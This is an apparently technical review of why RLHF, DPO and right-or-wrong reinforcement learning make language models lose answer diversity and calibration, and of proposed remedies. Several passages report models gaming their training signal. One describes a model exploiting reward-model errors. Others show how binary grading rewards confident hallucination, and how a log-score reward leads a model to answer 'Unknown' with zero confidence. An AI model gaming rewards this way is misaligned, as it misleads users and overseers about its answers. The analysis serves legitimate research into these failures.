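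Most preference data consist of comparisons, which contain less information than scores. Given two guesses, a rater who cares about squared error and one who cares about absolute error will both choose the closer one, so their choices can't show whether the best answer is 3 or 4. If raters compare all pairs of guesses equally often, and choose at random when two are equally close, 4 wins 62% of its comparisons and 3 wins 57%. The Bradley–Terry model then gives 4 the highest reward, even if every rater cares about squared error, for which 3 is better.

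### Averaging over different raters

The star example is a case of a general result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the true number of stars, the rater's income, or the instructions the rater received. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to one of the others. Voting theorists have long studied this rule.

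The Borda count ignores how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. If 80% of users are well off, find the information slightly annoying and lose 1 unit of utility each, while the other 20% gain 20 each, mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons. If the reference model mentioned the grant half the time, the optimal model at β = 0.1 would mention it about once in a million conversations.

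With more than two answers, the majority's favourite can lose. Suppose 60 raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40 prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A. Without C, it would rank A first. The 60 raters could also put A first by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to give people such reasons to misreport their preferences.

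The reward ranks answers by their average value to the raters if the raters' deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, with differences that cluster around zero. Deviations caused by ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition. Opinions about the Pell Grant do not, because they differ far more than opinions about most sentences. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. They do not call the average the right goal, since a small group with extreme preferences could dominate it.

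Their experiment used HH-RLHF, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher on 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7% and the combined model on 25.1%.

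They then trained reward models to predict a distribution of rewards for each reply, which should be wide where the raters' standards conflict. When one version used the mean of this distribution as the score, it scored the harmful reply higher 32.1% of the time. Using the 1% quantile instead reduced this to 13.4% and left accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness unchanged at 66.2%. A reward model's distribution also has to be reduced to a single value, and here a low quantile worked much better than the mean. The experiment tested only the reward models and did not include training a chatbot with them.

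### Small differences in reward

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue that low diversity is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set, and not a failure of training. Dividing the optimum's formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and gives

log[g(y₁)/g(y₂)] = log[q(y₁)/q(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

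The ratio between two answers' probabilities therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the one with the higher reward becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. Few reward models are accurate enough to justify giving a difference of 0.1 that much weight.

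If two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever β is. For example, an answer that was nine times as likely as an alternative with the same reward is still nine times as likely after training. This matters most when an answer key gives every correct answer the same reward.

When a less likely answer has a higher reward, β determines which answer the trained model prefers. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the likelier of two good answers had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. The formula predicts a tie at β = 0.25/log 6.7, or about 0.13, and the trained model's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. A developer who wants the model to give both answers would have to set β almost exactly to the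 tie value, and another pair of answers would need a different value.

Some researchers have hoped to preserve diversity by reversing the KL penalty. The usual version, called reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers and mainly penalises it for giving answers that the reference model rarely gives. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, and rises without limit if the trained model abandons any of them. It sounds like the right tool, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum becomes

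β q(y) / [Λ − r(y)],

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the 60/40 case this gives A 89% at β = 0.1 instead of 98%, and 99% at β = 0.01. Concentration sets in more slowly, but it still sets in. Equal rewards again leave the reference ratios unchanged, because they make the denominator the same for both answers.

An experiment in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is consistent with this. It compared the paper's method with several penalties, including forward and reverse KL, on a small controlled task with many correct answers. Each penalty either reduced the share of correct answers or moved the model further than the paper's method did from the reference model's mixture of correct answers.

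### If raters prefer familiar text

So far, answers of equal quality have kept their reference ratios. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that in practice the likelier answer has an advantage, because raters prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. They represent this as a bonus for typical text,

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log q(y),

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

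q(y) exp([r_true(y) + α log q(y)]/β) = q(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β),

before rescaling. Among answers of equal quality, then, training raises every reference probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β. This is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that it acts on complete answers and not on one token at a time. The bias works as a tiebreaker, and a small β makes it stronger.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. These estimates are strong statistical evidence for a positive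 relationship.

Calling the relationship a bias is harder to justify. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or organisation, and the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful. Part of α could therefore reflect real differences in quality.

The size of the effect is also much less certain than its direction. Taken at face value, α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 give γ = 6.7, so three equally funny jokes with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would end up at about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. But Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. If raters respond to the average log-probability per token, then for a joke of 100 tokens the relevant α is a hundredth as large, γ is about 1.06, and the first joke rises only from 50% to 51%. With that smaller α and β = 0.01, γ would be 1.57. Zhang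 and colleagues' remedy is to prompt the model differently, without changing its training.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence, after rescaling, gives the updated probability. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, so training fits the model as closely as possible to the updated distribution. They see the KL penalty as essential to this objective rather than as a patch that keeps training stable. Without it, the objective would favour a model that gives only the highest-reward answer, which they consider the wrong goal for a language model even if the reward is perfect.

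In the 60/40 case, suppose the reference model produces A or B with equal probability, and a randomly chosen rater approves of A with probability 0.6 and of B with probability 0.4. If we learn that one rater approved of the answer, the probability that it was A is 60%, which is the optimum at β = 1. If we learn that ten raters independently approved, the probability is 0.6¹⁰/(0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰), or 98%, which is the optimum at β = 0.1. Setting β = 0.1 therefore amounts to counting each rater's opinion ten times. The 98% is defensible as the probability that the answer was A given ten approvals, but not as an estimate of the share of people who prefer A.

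This reading also separates two decisions, as Korbak and colleagues emphasise. A developer first chooses the distribution the model should have, then chooses how to approximate it. One way is to train the model, and another is to sample from the original model and discard unacceptable answers, which needs no training.

One objection is that people often want the single best answer. Someone who asks for a translation has no use for the second-best one, and a doctor who knows which treatment is best shouldn't sometimes pick another at random. When variety is valuable, as when someone wants ten ideas for a story, the developer could encourage it directly by giving a lower reward to an idea that repeats an earlier one. There is no reason to expect ordinary web text to have the right amount of variety.

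Korbak and colleagues accept in a footnote that there is a case for this in translation and summarisation. They reply that a full distribution lets us measure the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often poor, so methods that use the whole distribution, such as minimum Bayes risk decoding, can do better. The first reply works only if the probabilities are still meaningful after training, and a model that turns a 60/40 split into 98% has lost much of that information. The second reply is about the model's most probable answer, but the objection is about the answer with the highest reward, which may be a good one.

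A better reply is that the reward is imperfect. Korbak and colleagues note, among the limitations of RLHF, that a model can exploit errors in its reward model and that raters in two well-known projects agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. The answer with the highest measured reward may then be one that the reward model badly misjudges, and staying near the reference model limits the damage. The case for a single answer is therefore strongest when the reward is reliable and the question has one best answer, and much weaker when a reward model scores a contested opinion.

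The Bayesian reading describes an optimum that real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which favours this reading, reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, current practice is to use a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning models omit the KL term. Without that term, nothing in the stated objective corresponds to a prior, although stopping early still keeps the model near its starting point.

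### Why DPO can collapse further

DPO skips the reward model. The formula for the optimum implies that r(y) = β log[g(y)/q(y)] + β log Z, so any trained model can be treated as though it were the optimum for some reward. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) goes through the derivation. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry model cancels Z, since only differences matter, and the loss for a comparison in which a rater preferred answer w to answer l is

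−log σ(β log[p(w)/q(w)] − β log[p(l)/q(l)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability.

If the data contain 60 votes for A and 40 for B, the total loss is lowest where σ(z) equals 0.6, and DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. But preference datasets often have only one vote per pair. With a single vote for A, as with unanimous support, the loss −log σ(z) keeps falling as A becomes more probable relative to B, so at its minimum B has zero probability, whatever β is. If raters would have split 60/40 on a question, whether training favours A or B depends on which rater happened to see it.

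Unanimous votes imply an infinite difference in reward, so a Bradley–Terry reward model has the same problem in principle. In practice it has to fit many similar comparisons at once and usually settles on a moderate difference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports an argument by Azar and others that dropping the reward model removes this restraint, so DPO can produce a model that always gives the same answer. *Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (2024) attributes this to the lack of an explicit reward model combined with a scale on which certainty has an infinite value. Real DPO models don't reach this extreme, because the network also has to fit many comparisons and developers normally stop training after a few passes through the data. How close they get to it depends on when training stops, which the formula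 for the optimum doesn't include.

Azar and others proposed identity policy optimisation (IPO), which uses the probability of winning a comparison as the reward, so the reward can't exceed 1. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be A or B, and the penalty coefficient is 0.1. If every rater prefers A, A's reward is 0.75 and B's is 0.25, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win. The optimal policy then gives A a probability of 99.3%, not 100%. If only 60% of raters prefer A, the rewards are 0.55 and 0.45, and A's probability is 73%.

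### Soft preference learning

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It can be split into a reward for varied answers (the entropy of p) and a reward for answers that the reference model finds likely, and β controls both. Their method, soft preference learning, gives the first its own coefficient, λ. The optimum becomes proportional to

q(y)^(β/λ) exp(r(y)/λ).

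When λ = β, this is the usual formula. Raising λ has the same effect as sampling complete answers from the usual optimum at temperature λ/β. In the 60/40 case with β = 0.1, A gets 98% at λ = 0.1 and 88% at λ = 0.2. At λ = 1 it gets 60%, the same share as among the raters.

The formula also suggests that high values of λ will reduce quality. At λ = 1 and β = 0.1, training raises the reference probabilities to the power 0.1. A sensible sentence that was 10¹⁸ times as likely as a garbled one is then only 63 times as likely, unless the reward model also gives the garbled one a lower reward. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell at high values of λ, and that values between β and 1 gave the best results.

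They tested the method on versions of Mistral-7B. For chat, they compared it with DPO sampled at higher temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft preference learning had the better trade-off between quality and diversity in all nine combinations of measures, but in only six when they also allowed sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens. They also tested mathematics problems that an instruction-tuned Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve. With 128 attempts per problem, soft preference learning beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO at a higher temperature by 4%. It needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

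On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best, and models trained for more diversity did worse when they had only one attempt. This is the same trade-off as between choosing the more likely side of a biased coin and drawing a side at random.

On MMLU and TruthfulQA, DPO was worse calibrated than the model it started from, measured from the probabilities of the answer letters. Soft preference learning also reduced this calibration error, and with enough entropy brought it below the starting model's, while accuracy stayed close to DPO's. Raising λ slightly gave better accuracy and calibration than DPO. These results are good, but they come from one family of 7-billion-parameter models.

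### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward and leave the penalty alone. In Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers that reach it, the one that the reference model finds most likely becomes the anchor, z. The method then replaces the reward of every good answer y with

r(z) + β log[q(z)/q(y)].

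Substituting this reward into the optimum cancels q(y), so each good answer gets the same weight, q(z) exp(r(z)/β). The bonus for a rare good answer exactly offsets its lower probability under q. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward.

In the 60/40 case, if both answers are over the threshold for a good answer, MARA's target is 50/50. The raters' shares no longer affect the target, which suits a list of story ideas better than a summary of public opinion. Each good string gets equal probability, so an idea with ten acceptable wordings gets ten times the probability of an idea with only one.

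GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Under the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. By the formula, equal rewards should have preserved the base model's ratio, so the result was probably partly due to chance during training, because a number that stops appearing among the samples can no longer earn a reward. With MARA, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

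They also used MARA to train models that propose drug molecules. In one task, these models found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules on average, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, a gain larger than the typical variation between runs. The molecules fell into fewer structurally different groups (59 compared with 67), but this difference was about as large as the variation between MARA's own runs.

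For open-ended chat, Qwen3-1.7B was trained against one reward model, and its answers to separate creative prompts were scored with another. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement-learning methods.

| Method | Reward in training | Reward from the other model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
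| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA scored slightly lower than RLOO on the training reward and higher on the other reward model. With forward KL, its advantages over RLOO on the other reward model and in the number of distinct kinds of answer were each about twice the standard error of the difference. With reverse KL, the version closest to ordinary practice, both advantages were small enough to be chance. Semantic diversity didn't improve in either version and stayed below its level before training.

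## Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an answer key or a program replaces the raters, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The 60/40 splits of preference data still occur whenever the model can't distinguish questions that have different keys, even though each question has one fixed key.

### One key for each question

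Suppose the training data describe 100 patients with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The key is appendicitis for 60 of them and a kidney stone for the other 40, and nothing in the descriptions separates the two groups. The model therefore has to use one policy for all 100. If it answers "appendicitis" with probability a, its average reward is

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a,

which is highest at a = 1. Averaged over questions that look the same to the model, the reward for an answer is the probability that the answer is correct, so the best policy always gives the most probable one. Cross-entropy training on the same 100 keys would favour a 60/40 mixture, which earns only 0.52.

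Since the grader usually accepts any wording, this means the most probable semantic class and not the most probable string.

A KL penalty preserves some of the reference model's spread across answers. If the reference model gives appendicitis 60% and the alternative 40%, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives appendicitis 92%. Without the penalty, a reader who sees the answer "appendicitis" can't tell whether the model gave it 60% or 99% before this training.

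### How training drives answers apart

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how the mixture disappears. In their simplified setting, each possible answer has one adjustable score, the scores determine the probabilities, and training raises the average reward in tiny steps. Let pᵢ be the probability of answer i, and let aᵢ be the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's average reward. Then

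d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

For the two diagnoses, the right-hand side equals 0.4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of appendicitis. This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the odds of appendicitis keep growing until the model almost always outputs that diagnosis.

The factor pᵢ appears because the model samples likelier answers more often, so training reinforces them more often. This can change the odds even between two correct answers. Suppose a question has two correct answers, which the model gives 30% and 10% of the time, and the model gives a wrong answer the remaining 60% of the time. Both correct answers earn a reward of 1, but under the equation the odds between them still rise from 3:1 to about 24:1 by the time the model is right 99% of the time. The optimum under a KL penalty would have kept the odds at 3:1.

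Sinha and colleagues' equation doesn't support their stronger claim that collapse is unavoidable even when rewards are equal. If every possible answer has the same reward, all the a terms are zero and the probabilities change only by chance. Adding a KL penalty also changes the objective, and therefore the equation.

Sampling is another cause of collapse, because training can only reinforce correct answers that appear among the samples, and rare ones often don't. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this selection bias in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. They also prove that if training uses a KL penalty and every correct answer is found, each one gains probability in proportion to what it already had. They count this as a further cause of collapse, but proportional gains don't change the ratios between correct answers.

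As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the answer's share of the samples. They build this into GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. In theory, training then makes each answer's probability proportional to its average reward. For the 100 patients, this gives a 60/40 split, the same mixture that minimises cross-entropy, and lowers accuracy by eight points.

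They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of problems with many valid answers, such as finding every block structure that fits a view from above. The trained model found 90.0% of the valid structures, compared with 31.6% for ordinary GRPO. On a task about causal graphs, it found 43.9% with the best of 15 combinations of settings, compared with 16.0% for GRPO. The other 14 combinations also beat GRPO, with results ranging from 17.6% to 42.2%.

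*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), which keeps the ordinary reward and adds a term to the training loss to counterbalance it. Within each group of samples, DMPO gives each response a target share proportional to exp(reward/α). If two of eight responses are correct and α = 0.2, each correct response has a target of 49%. The added term is the squared difference between these targets and the shares implied by the model's probabilities.

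If each group contains one response of each kind, answers are one token long and α is very small, the target for appendicitis is 100% for 60 of the 100 patients and 0% for the other 40. A squared penalty is smallest at the mean of its targets, so the term DMPO adds would favour a 60/40 split if it acted alone. The GRPO part of the loss still favours answering appendicitis every time, so the result depends on how the developer weights the two parts. DMPO therefore opposes the incentive to maximise but doesn't remove it, as dividing rewards by frequency does.

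DMPO's main tests were hard optimisation problems, such as route planning, where many solutions are valid and few are nearly optimal. Its solutions scored 43.9% for quality on text problems, against 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% against 38.4% on problems with images. These modest gains in quality are only indirect evidence that the model's answers became more varied.

### One attempt and many attempts

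A common measure of lost variety is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that always says "appendicitis" correctly diagnoses 60 of the 100 patients, however many attempts it gets. A model that samples 60/40 correctly diagnoses 52% of them with one attempt, 76% with two and 99% with eight.

Trained models show a similar crossing. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, and the base models did better with many. *What Outcome RL Buys* (October 2026) reports from the same study that, on two mathematics benchmarks with up to 1,024 attempts, only 0% to 1% of the problems were solvable by the trained model but not by the base model.

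Newer results show a similar but smaller effect. For example, *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reports that RLVR raised Qwen3-14B's one-attempt score by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its 64-attempt score from 66.7% to 63.3%. With 4 to 16 attempts, the trained model was still about 4.8 points ahead, so somebody who asks only a few times would benefit from the training.

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026), Zhou found that the losses were concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight samples contains a correct response 8% of the time, while 256 attempts would include one 92% of the time. Training therefore seldom reinforces the rare solution, which can disappear as the model changes. Zhou's remedy keeps the model close to the base distribution on such problems and sharpens it on the others. It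 beat ordinary GRPO both with one attempt and with many. Gai and colleagues also improved both scores by giving a bonus to correct responses that were unlikely under the base model.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (October 2026) argues that every improvement in a model's performance with one attempt worsens its performance with many. The successes of Zhou and of Gai and colleagues don't refute this, because both compare their methods with ordinary reinforcement learning, not with the base model. They do show that developers can reduce the loss.

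These curves can mislead. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (September 2026) points out that base models tend to write longer solutions, so a tight length limit cuts off more of their answers and can create or hide a crossing. With a very large k, a model can also succeed by luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Whether training can take a model beyond its base is also still debated. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) contends that it can, given a suitable sequence of problems.

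### Adding "I don't know"

Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a mistake, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the other gave partial credit. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

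Their proposal is to state a threshold t in the question and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct one and 0 for "I don't know". If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of 67%.)

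For the 100 patients, the model should still answer "appendicitis" at a threshold of 50%, because the expected score is 0.2. At 75%, the same answer has an expected score of −0.6, so the model should decline. If training works as intended, a reader can infer from an answer that its probability was above the threshold t, which is never possible with ordinary grading.

Getting one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states proved difficult. In an earlier attempt by Wu and others, the model's behaviour hardly changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in GRPO that divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model declines in six of eight responses and gives a wrong answer in two. The penalty for each wrong answer is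 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. After the division, each wrong answer gets an update of −1.73 and each refusal gets +0.58 at both thresholds, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

Without the division, the wrong answers get −0.75 at the lower threshold and −6.75 at the higher one. Very high thresholds then dominate training, so He and colleagues gradually shrink the rewards there. Because they shrink all three rewards by the same factor, the break-even point stays at t.

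Their 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the threshold. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

It worked much better for mathematics than for obscure facts. On AIME, the model's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 9 percentage points across targets from 0% to 90%, compared with 26 for ordinary RLVR. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, the average shortfall was 38 points, compared with 39 for ordinary RLVR. The model was right on only about 5% of those questions when it had to answer, so it should have declined nearly all of them at most thresholds.

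### Scoring a stated confidence

A model can also report its probability directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a strictly proper score for the probability of an event. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

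p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p². Because p² rises with p, the best answer is still the mode, but the confidence stated with it estimates how likely it is to be true. For the 100 patients, "appendicitis, 60%" has an expected reward of 0.36, "kidney stone, 40%" has 0.16 and "appendicitis, 100%" has 0.20.

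*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this reward is closely related to the abstention threshold. In a rescaled version of the threshold game, a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model that states confidence q should answer whenever t is below q. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns q − q²/2 if it is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives the RLCR rewards, 2q − q² and −q². A stated confidence therefore covers every threshold at once. For example, a reader who needs 75% can discard an answer marked 60%.

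Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed neither, one or both of those paragraphs, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
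|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR had nearly the same accuracy as RLVR and far better calibration. The base model's calibration error of 0.53 was measured on the confidence it wrote down, while the earlier evidence that base models are calibrated was based on agreement among sampled answers, so the two results don't conflict.

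Changing the reward reduced error more than changing the prompt did. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without this analysis. But on unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's error was still 0.21. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question from these datasets, the confidences in competing answers often added up to more than 100%.

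### When a wrong answer pays

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, so it might seem a natural replacement for squared error. But if a correct answer earns 1 + log q and a wrong one earns log(1 − q), an honest report has an expected reward of

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 this is 0.100 − 0.230 − 0.095, or about −0.23. If the model instead gives an answer it is sure is wrong, such as "banana", with a confidence of zero, it earns 0 + log 1 = 0, which is more than it earns by making its best guess.

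The score is still proper, because reporting honest confidence gives the best expected score for any given answer. The problem is which answer the model chooses. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected penalty under squared error is p(1 − p), which is never larger than the expected reward for correctness, p. The expected logarithmic penalty is larger than p whenever p is below about 0.648. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score is safe if the reward for correctness is large enough, but the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

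In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and on DeepMath, a set of math problems. The table gives the accuracy after training.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
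|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score divided by 5.3 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

Doubling the squared error makes the expected reward for honest reporting p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. This reward therefore has the same flaw, with a lower break-even point. On HotpotQA, the relative losses were largest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

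The collapse on DeepMath was more complete than the theory requires, since the model should still have benefited from answering problems it could solve reliably. Tan and colleagues leave open when such collapses occur. The last row shows a simple fix. With a smaller weight on the log score, honest effort is the better strategy for any p above 1/203, and limiting the stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 extends this to smaller values of p.

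### Several answers in one response

A model trained with RLCR reports a 60% probability of appendicitis but not which diagnoses make up the other 40%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list minus the average squared error of the confidences. If a question has only one correct answer, the first term is 1 when the list contains it and 0 otherwise, so the best list holds the K most probable answers.

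They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per question on three tasks. DDXPlus contains brief patient descriptions, each of which may have several acceptable diagnoses. Their version of HotpotQA has one correct answer per question but leaves out some of the evidence. MBPP asks for short Python programs, and programs with different structures count as different answers. For comparison, they trained single-answer models with RLCR and sampled each one three times.

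| Task | Answers per response | Correct answers per set of three | Tokens per set | Accuracy of the top answer | Its calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | One | 0.65 | 1,378 | 55% | 0.02 |
| DDXPlus | Three | 0.77 | 510 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | One | 0.22 | 1,782 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Three | 0.27 | 622 | 19% | 0.31 |
| MBPP | One | 0.89 | 518 | 27% | 0.53 |
| MBPP | Three | 1.38 | 251 | 48% | 0.37 |

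The lists contained more correct answers than three separate samples. They also used 35% to 48% as many tokens, because separate samples repeat much of the same reasoning. When the single-answer model was only prompted to list three diagnoses, it gave 0.49 correct diagnoses per set, fewer than when it answered three times.

On DDXPlus the top answer became 12 percentage points less accurate, or 8 points less when the reward didn't include confidences. One likely reason is that the reward counts a correct diagnosis equally wherever it appears on the list, so it doesn't encourage the model to put the most likely one first. Accuracy didn't fall this way on HotpotQA, and on MBPP the first program was right much more often, so the gain there can't come only from having two extra chances.

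HotpotQA was the only task on which the model's confidence in its top answer was less reliable when it gave three answers than when it gave one. The model strongly tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. A list with confidences of 40%, 30% and 30%, for instance, leaves no probability for any other answer. Training rewarded the model for keeping the total at or below 100%, and the squared error should have pushed the total much lower. But the model seldom tried lower totals, so it had little chance to learn that they scored better.

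## Asking for a random number or a survey respondent's answer

When each patient has one correct diagnosis, always giving the most likely diagnosis earns the highest reward. But when someone asks for a random number from 1 to 100, no number is more correct than another. A reply of 42 is fine for one person, but if 200 people ask and most of them get 42, the model isn't choosing randomly, and none of them could tell from the one number they saw.

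The only randomness in a language model's answer comes from the decoding method, so to choose uniformly among 100 numbers, the model has to give each one a probability of 1%. To imitate a population in which 60% of people agree with a statement, it has to give "agree" a probability of 60%. In Wagner and Abend's terms, these are requests for which the response distribution should match the event distribution.

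### Two hundred requests for the same draw

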